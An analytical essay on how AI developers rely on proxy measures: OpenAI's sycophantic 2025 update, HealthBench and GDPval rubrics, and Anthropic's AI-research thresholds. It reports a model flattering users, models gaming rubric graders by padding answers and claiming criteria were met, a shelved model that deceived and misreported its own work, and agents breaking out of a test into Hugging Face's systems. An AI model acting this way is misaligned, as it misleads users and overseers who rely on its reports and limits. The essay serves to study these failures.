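| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users | Among the best candidates |
| A/B tests with a small number of users | Thumbs, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like it |
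| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it felt slightly off |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language.

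OpenAI and three of its employees differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. The employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but managers would have had less excuse for overlooking a specific concern than a vague one.

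OpenAI described the choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and launched it because of the positive signals from users. Those signals were not fully independent of the training, since a model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in an A/B test that counts them. If users reward flattery in both the training feedback and the A/B test, the test repeats the error in the training signal.

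None of the other tests was designed to detect the fault. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for how models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process. It had not yet added its research on mirroring and emotional reliance to that process either. The safety tests mainly covered people trying to cause harm, but a sycophantic model can harm a user who has asked for nothing dangerous. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

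A calculation with invented figures shows how much the testers' doubts should have counted. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault that the existing tests don't cover. Testers object to 80% of these faulty updates and to 30% of the sound ones. Their objection then raises the chance of such a fault from 10% to 23%:

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.23

Good scores in mathematics don't change the 23% figure, because they provide no evidence about the fault. Most objections would be false alarms, but a 23% chance of a real fault is a good reason to investigate before releasing an update to 500 million people.

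### Capture, a missing metric or a misjudgement

The release may have been an ordinary error rather than value capture. If so, managers had conflicting evidence, chose wrongly and corrected the mistake quickly. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, compared OpenAI's second account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug". Hindsight also makes the testers' warning look stronger than it may have seemed at the time, particularly if they had objected to many updates that turned out well.

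The lack of a sycophancy metric explains more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's main conclusion was that it urgently needed sycophancy tests. A poor sycophancy score would have given managers a number to weigh against the A/B results. But the testers had noticed the problem without such a test, so its absence doesn't fully explain why their judgement counted for so little.

The case for value capture is that OpenAI launched the version users approved of, despite its own written rules discouraging sycophancy and the doubts of the people it had assigned to judge behaviour. This fits Nguyen's description of application capture. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important metric by then.

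The reporters also say that GG, the version OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, but going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain problems that continued through the spring and summer.

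OpenAI defends the return rate by arguing that people come back to a useful product. Commercial pressure could also have produced the same decision without anyone mistaking approval for usefulness, as with Nguyen's law school administrators. OpenAI did override a favourable metric when it withdrew HH, though only after users had complained loudly. Application capture still seems the best description of the launch itself, because OpenAI had evidence about the fuller value and let the approval figures outweigh it. One launch isn't enough evidence that those figures dominated the company's decisions in general.

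### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch based on qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try an early "alpha" version. It had already promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

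OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) later introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance. Such reliance overlaps with sycophancy, but a model can encourage dependence without endorsing a false claim. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an improvement on emotional reliance for users under 18.

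Independent results are mixed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an October 2025 comparison by Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford. They found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. A year later, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from various developers and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI had promised more personalisation as one of its responses to the April episode. Letting users choose a personality is different from giving the model a profile of them, but the result is a reason to test personalisation features for sycophancy.

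OpenAI has continued to give outsiders early access in some form. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 partners before release. It is harder to find a launch that OpenAI stopped because testers objected despite good metrics.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI did shelve a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

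OpenAI already had a test for part of this problem. It built the test, which measures whether a model exceeds its authorised scope, after its agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The press reports on GPT-6.1 don't establish whether this test exposed that model's faults.

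In 2025 the tests were favourable but testers had doubts, whereas in 2026 the tests gave poor results. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had nevertheless become better at finishing tasks. OpenAI therefore let bad behaviour outweigh a gain in capability, much as a separate minimum for behaviour would require. This is good evidence that behaviour can now block a launch, but not that a tester's doubt can do so without support from test results. The delay was also fairly short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, nearly two months later.

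### When the doubt becomes a score

Yang and colleagues used three sycophancy tests, which measure different kinds of agreement. SycEval measures how often a model abandons correct answers to mathematical and medical questions in response to increasingly forceful rebuttals. An opinion test by Perez and colleagues measures how often the model sides with a user's beliefs after reading a description of them. ELEPHANT examines personal advice, including whether the model accepts the user's premise without challenge. In the table, a higher score means more sycophancy, and the brackets give the change in percentage points since the stage when the model learned from example answers.

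| Finished model | SycEval | Opinion test | ELEPHANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 42.6% (−10.8) | 91.7% (−0.1) | 74.5% (−2.1) |
| OLMo 3 | 67.9% (+7.4) | 93.5% (+13.9) | 86.8% (+2.9) |
| Tülu 3 | 45.7% (−5.2) | 93.5% (+8.7) | 74.0% (−0.5) |

Later training made Tülu 3 better at defending correct answers but more likely to echo opinions, so its developer could truthfully announce less sycophancy by reporting only its SycEval results. Results on a single test can also change with the prompt's layout. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, found that moving an instruction about answer format changed how often models gave in, and concluded that such details can decide which model looks more sycophantic.

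A model can also score well on a sycophancy measure by disagreeing too much. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 test messages and labelled the claims in them by validity, so that models are not penalised for agreeing with a user who is right. Their automatic grader matched human judgements about 92% of the time, but it flags only inappropriate agreement, so it would never flag a model that disputed every claim. They class strong challenges to valid claims as a separate error. A developer would need to report that error alongside the main rate, as with refusals of harmless requests.

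One of Model Behavior's complaints about HH was that it tried to prolong conversations. These messages can't test for that because each calls for a single reply. A developer who relied on the score could fix the flattery and miss the other problems the testers noticed.

OpenAI built its scope test after the Hugging Face break-in and added sycophancy tests after HH. The next fault of this kind will probably also appear before anyone has a test for it. To act on it in time, testers would need the authority to delay a release while colleagues investigate. They could save the conversations that troubled them, run the same prompts on the old version, and ask people who don't know which version is which to compare the answers. A few hundred comparisons might take days, whereas a good benchmark can take months. A record of false alarms would show how much weight the testers' doubts deserve.

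The testers' judgement is also a proxy, and it can drift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team had helped turn ChatGPT from a "prudent robot" into a warm, empathetic friend. People who spend years making a product warmer may become slower to notice when it is too warm, so some reviewers should come from outside the team.

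## HealthBench and GDPval: expert judgement turned into a score

OpenAI's testers felt that something was wrong with the April 2025 update, but their impressions didn't give OpenAI a test it could repeat on the next version. A rubric makes expert judgement repeatable, because a program can check any number of answers against criteria the experts have written. In May 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, which uses rubrics to score answers to health questions. Later that year it published GDPval, in which professionals compare a model's work with that of a person in the same occupation. HealthBench scores are a proxy for whether advice is good for the patient, and GDPval scores are a proxy for usefulness in paid work.

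### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message for the model to answer. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, a language model generated most of the conversations from lists that physicians drew up. Physicians then wrote separate criteria for each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that HealthBench involved 262 physicians and has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. The physicians come from 60 countries and 26 specialties.

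Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes something an answer should avoid. The formula is

score = total points of all criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose a user reports chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began and −8 for recommending a risky drug. An answer that does all three gets (10 + 5 − 8) / (10 + 5) = 7/15, or 47%. An answer that only asks when the pain began gets 5/15, or 33%. The first answer scores higher despite recommending the risky drug, because points from other criteria can offset the penalty.

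OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides which criteria each answer meets. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another. This is good evidence that a model can apply the criteria, but it doesn't show that physicians would prefer the answer with the higher score, because a rubric can omit something that matters to them.

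### Models that outscore physicians

In tests from September 2024, physicians writing without AI scored lowest, and physicians who edited a model's answers improved them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians. OpenAI's harder successor to HealthBench, HealthBench Professional, has 525 tasks, selected from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and a chatbot, according to *MDIA* (2026), a study of a diagnostic system. Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 on it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. In November 2026, the *KMed-31B Technical Report* reported scores of 59.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.8 for Claude Opus 5, both in non-thinking mode.

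A long answer has more chances to meet a criterion. HealthBench Professional therefore comes with a correction for length:

adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points and a shorter one gains them. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations from the original benchmark, the KMed report uses a value of c that takes off 7.8 points per 1,000 extra characters. KMed-31B is a medical model that its developers didn't train to write at any particular length. The report's formula and average lengths give these approximate scores on HealthBench Hard:

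| Model | Average length | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 4,100 characters | 41.7 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,700 characters | 38.9 | 41.2 |

The correction reverses the order and probably makes the comparison fairer, but it treats every extra sentence the same, whether it is padding or a warning the patient needs.

OpenAI also returned to direct expert review. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes asking physicians to write answers without AI, then having a separate panel of physicians compare them with models' answers. Over 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant higher than the physicians and older models, and found that it missed fewer warning signs. This kind of review can test whether a rubric score still matches expert judgement. But OpenAI sells the model and ran the comparison itself, and the panel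 judged written answers without measuring what happened to patients who followed them.

### GDPval: professionals compare finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. The researchers recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks. In one, an audio technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone and loudspeaker and listing the connections. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours each on average. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times before it was accepted.

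For 220 of the tasks, professionals from the same occupation compared unlabelled deliverables by models and people. They could consider anything that mattered in their work, including layout and tone, without needing a list of criteria. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons with human work. The comparison was not perfectly blind, since models have recognisable styles and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

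Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement, compared with 50% if they had picked winners at random. A win rate also counts a catastrophic loss the same as a narrow one. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a person's. These experts thought GPT-5's work was better in about 23% of cases. They rated about 29% of the losing work as bad or worse, including 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis.

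The win rate also says little by itself about time saved. A professional took an average of 404 minutes to do one of the tasks, and an expert took 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time. If a professional tries GPT-5 once and redoes the task whenever its work is worse, the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the professional, but using it this way saves only 11% of the professional's time. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

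### Replacing the professionals with models

Expert comparison is expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues had three people grade each of a model's three attempts at 220 tasks, which makes 1,980 gradings per model at more than an hour each. They therefore trained a version of GPT-5 to do the comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, which they describe as only 5 points below the experts' agreement with one another. But chance alone would produce 50% agreement. The experts exceeded that by 21 points and the automatic grader by 16, so the grader's agreement above chance was about a quarter lower than the experts'.

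The grader was less reliable on work by capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues released the grader publicly but still recommended grading by human experts.

Much of the later use of GDPval has not involved expert graders. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks models on the same 220 tasks using Chatbot Arena's method for ranking models from votes, but the votes come from language models. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of about 26 points either way, so the order of the three is uncertain.

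According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the judges are models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the company picks one of them for each comparison. Using three developers limits the effect of any one judge's bias towards models from its own developer. But this ranking shows only which model's work the judge models rate higher, whereas in GDPval professionals judged whether a model's work was as good as a person's. Reading 1866 as a measure of professional quality therefore relies on the judges' agreement with professionals, which Patwardhan and colleagues measured for a different grader and much weaker models. This is a clear example of relocation, at least for readers who no longer look for the human comparison.

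### Rubric scores as training rewards

A program that can score any answer can also be used to train a model, as thumbs-up ratings helped to train GPT-4o. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) trained models on rubric scores, and many others have since done the same. The method suits subjects such as medicine, where no program can check whether an answer is right. Three experiments from 2026 tested whether the answers improve along with the score.

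In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B to grade the answers. Every 25 training steps, three leading models checked the criteria that the grader newly credited the model with meeting. When GPT-4o-mini graded medical answers, the share of these credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. GPT-4o-mini often accepted answers that did only half of what a criterion required, or that mentioned the right subject without making the right claim.

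A better grader did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. With the rubric, the three checkers preferred the medical model trained with the strong grader to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain. Experts can list useful facts more easily than all the ways an answer might mislead.

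The experiment closest to HealthBench is *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which trained a small model on medical rubrics and tested it on two kinds of HealthBench criteria. The first were the ordinary criteria for each conversation. The second were kept out of training and were criteria that several physicians had agreed on for critical behaviour, such as stating clearly that someone needs emergency care. The score on the ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the physicians' agreed criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

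Told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the agreed criteria for that case. One of them required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in a long text. The researchers had also edited 300 of the untrained model's answers by hand-picked rules to find out what the reward paid for:

| Change to the answer | Ordinary rubric reward | Grouped rubric reward |
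|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Rewording alone changed an answer's reward by about one point, so the ordinary rubric imposed practically no penalty for the risky test and the missing advice.

In the same study, however, two model judges that saw no rubric rated the trained model's writing and dialogue as better, though they disagreed about science. None of the three experiments asked human experts to judge the trained models' answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their checkers' verdicts on single criteria matched human experts' about as well as the experts' matched one another's, but models may share faults that experts would notice. The trained models were small, so the results don't show that ChatGPT or its competitors have been damaged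 in this way.

### What the defences achieved

The trained model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* wrote four times as much as before, but cutting its answers by 42% left the score on the physicians' agreed criteria almost unchanged. The extra length was mostly a symptom of the problem, so HealthBench's length correction probably can't prevent this kind of failure by itself.

Changing how the points add up worked better. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorted each rubric's criteria into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. If the three criteria in the chest pain example formed one group, the answer that recommended the risky drug would score 0 instead of 7/15. Grouping alone recovered about a third of the loss. The full method, which also cancels a group's credit for faults such as delaying urgent care, raised the score on the agreed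 criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering the ordinary score. That was still far below the untrained model's 54.1, although that model met fewer of the ordinary criteria.

Some benchmarks give credit only when an answer meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had the top score on GDP.pdf, a test of work with long professional documents, meeting all the experts' criteria on 33.2% of tasks. Each task has about 13 criteria, so a model that met each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about 34% of tasks. Like separate minimums, this rule prevents easy points from hiding a serious omission, but an answer that misses one criterion gets zero, the same as a useless answer.

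Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make the rubric harder to game, much as Manheim recommends for metrics in general, by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. Without this change, the training grader's score on HealthBench Hard kept rising to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. The method slowed the decline but did not stop it. Leaving out half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%. On science questions it raised that average from 50.4% to 57.4%, but the score still fell more than 16 points from its peak.

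Other defences deal with narrower tricks. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), models learned to claim that their answers were correct or met the rubric, and the grader sometimes rewarded the claim. The researchers then required the grader to quote the text that satisfied each criterion. Late in one training run, all eight sampled answers earned full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so rubric scores no longer separated better answers from worse ones on those prompts. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training begins.

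Developers can also stop training earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the three checkers' scores, whereas the training grader's score kept rising until near the end. The measure needs no outside judge, but it can't detect that a rubric omits something important, because it uses the rubric as the standard.

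### The Oxford trial: models alone and with users

Even a rubric that physicians fully endorse scores only the model's text, but what happens to a patient also depends on what the patient tells the model and does with the reply. Researchers led from the University of Oxford studied this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025). They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios from a set of ten, and asked them which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source. They also tested the three models on the scenarios without users.

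| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The models had the knowledge, at least for naming conditions, but users' decisions reflected little of it. A model tested alone received the whole scenario, while a person using one had to decide which details to mention and then pick the right suggestion from the reply. Neither scores on standard medical knowledge tests nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the result.

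The trial did not test HealthBench, and all three models are now old. HealthBench also rewards models for asking about missing details, and OpenAI's physicians found that GPT-5.5 Instant neglected this less often than older models did, which may well help real users. But most of HealthBench's conversations are model-generated, so they may share the weakness of the simulated patients. GDPval has a similar limit. Experts considered about 89% of its tasks well specified, and when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context.

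Physicians who read a model's answers find faults that an average score can hide, but their review doesn't replace a trial with users. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians reviewed 888 answers by four chatbots and judged between 5% and 13% of them unsafe, depending on the chatbot.

### What rubrics preserve

The case for rubrics is strongest when the alternative is a multiple-choice test. An answer key records only which option the expert chose, whereas a rubric can also require an answer to ask about the patient's age, admit uncertainty or put the urgent advice first. A reader can then see which of these a model failed to do. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the damage because physicians had written down their requirement about buried advice and the researchers had kept it out of training. This suggests that a rubric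 kept out of training can still measure answers well after training on another rubric has made them worse.

Rubrics and expert comparisons also make disagreement measurable. GDPval's 71% agreement between graders shows a buyer how much the verdict depends on which professional does the grading. METR found the same with software maintainers, and academic reviewers disagree too. A multiple-choice key hides such disagreement once its writers have settled on an answer. A rubric score published only as an average also hides it, so this advantage depends on publishing the experts' separate verdicts.

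Experts' disagreements with a rubric can also help correct it. Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, had experts compare pairs of thorough answers. They often preferred one because the other contained hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the documents. Artificial Analysis explains that it and Harvey then revised their legal benchmark so that any serious hallucination gives a task a score of zero, however many criteria the work meets. One model looks for hallucinations, and another must confirm each one before it counts. The check covers only the documents supplied with the task, so a memo that cites an invented court decision could still receive full marks unless a lawyer reviews it.

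## Anthropic's AI research threshold: staff judgement and written risk reports

With HealthBench, OpenAI turned expert judgement into a score. Anthropic did the reverse when judging how close its models were to taking over AI research. It began with tests, switched to staff opinion and long written reports once models passed them, and has since returned to numerical measures of a different kind. All of these are proxies meant to give early warning. A company whose models do much of its research may build more capable models faster than it can make them safe. Each new model could also speed up work on the next, a process called recursive self-improvement.

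### What the tests could rule out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is its published set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The May 2025 version relied on fixed capability thresholds, one of which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic could release a model under its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but needed stronger safeguards if the model had passed one.

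Tests suit a rule like this as long as models fail them, because a model that can't repair a small training program can't do a researcher's job. But passing doesn't show that a model can do the job, which also involves choosing problems, noticing that an approach has failed and running a project for weeks.

Models reached that point quickly. One public benchmark asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reported that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark 15 months later. By August, Anthropic's own best task-based tests had saturated too, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR has had similar trouble with its time horizon. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,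 2026) reported that the relevant capabilities were also "getting harder to measure".

### Asking the staff

Anthropic came to rely more on the judgement of people who use its models. The case for this is strong because researchers see where a model gets stuck on real projects, and no test includes those projects. In the same essay, Anthropic argued that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

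In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview multiplied their output by about four, according to gentic.news. METR later drew on interviews and informal Slack polls, in which staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The two figures are hard to compare because the first is a median and the second is an average, and a few very high answers can raise an average without moving the median. For example, five answers of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 44 have a median of 4 and an average of 12.

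People may also mean different things by productivity. An engineer who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast, but if only two of the charts are useful, her work may be worth only twice as much. In its own survey of AI users in May 2026, METR therefore asked one question about speed and three about the value of what people produced.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from automated research to be very low, and used a staff survey as evidence. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the survey was poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

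Sample size matters most when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Suppose one researcher in ten believes a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. If the company asks 15 researchers at random, the chance that all say no is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. A unanimous "no" could therefore occur even if a sizeable minority of researchers disagree, and that minority might be the people who have used the model most.

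METR also objected to watching only for full automation, since AI could greatly speed up research long before it replaced a researcher. It recommended a larger sample, finer answer options and evidence that would change earlier.

### Written reports and their reviewers

The February report was part of a change to the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, introduced regular risk reports, in which the company sets out its evidence and reasoning about each danger. It also introduced rules for outside review of these reports. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that some of the old requirements had been "distorting our safety efforts". He acknowledged that many people had understood the old policy as a promise to pause if necessary.

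If Karnofsky is right about the distortion, the old thresholds had begun to capture the safety work they were supposed to guide. But he had pushed for the change for about a year, so he was not a neutral witness. The new policy is also much harder for outsiders to check, because they have to judge whether a long argument gives each piece of evidence the right weight rather than whether the company kept a fixed rule.

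METR, an outside reviewer, concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covered. METR's own tests suggested the model could not do research in key fields, and no one had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields.

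METR wrote two versions of this review, one of the report it first received and one to cover the revisions it expected Anthropic to make. It had done the same in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The reviewers therefore exposed faults and got the text changed. They agreed with the decision, however, so the February case can't show what happens when reviewers and the company disagree.

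According to Anthropic, version 3.2 of the policy, from April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to ask for outside reviews and required it to approve the reviewers. The Trust is a body of outsiders that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not asked for a review when Anthropic's next report appeared in August. METR reviewed parts of the August report anyway.

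In its 186-page August report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, though with less confidence, and wrote that AI made its research significantly faster but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read a private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

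Inside Anthropic, narrative reporting worked as its advocates hope, because the authors recorded a doubt that a pass mark would have hidden. But the public got a firmer statement than the one the authors had written for internal use. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic conceded his objections at several points but left its conclusions unchanged.

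### An index of automation

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a new metric, the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does it with no human involved. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

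Anthropic's own models did the rating. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI. The index depends heavily on where the raters draw the line between collaborating (AL3) and leading (AL4). At least 64% of the work was at AL3, so a slightly more generous rater who moved a quarter of that to AL4 would raise the index from 26% to 42%. Researchers could measure the size of this problem by rating a random sample of the same records without seeing the models' ratings.

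The index also measures how much of the work AI does, not how fast the work goes. If AI takes over 26 hours of a 100-hour project and finishes that part instantly, the project still takes 74 hours, so it goes only 1.35 times as fast. If AI also helps people do the rest in half the time, the project takes 37 hours and goes 2.7 times as fast, but the index is still 26%. People have still begun to use the index in forecasts. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027.

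OpenAI proposed a different number in late November, as Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports. It published the perplexity of its models over time and suggested that the industry use this to pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. It is cheap to calculate and needs no judge, but OpenAI's figures describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They would miss progress from later training or from better tools.

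### Measuring a twofold speed-up

By the summer, Anthropic's threshold had become a rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, restates it from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects

current rate of progress / fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much ≥ 2

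and when AI's contribution to research, not faster growth in computing power or other inputs, could plausibly explain the difference.

To measure this, METR had a team equal to about two and a half full-time people work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied unreleased models' scores, staff numbers, and figures on training compute and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

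The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggested that this ratio may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

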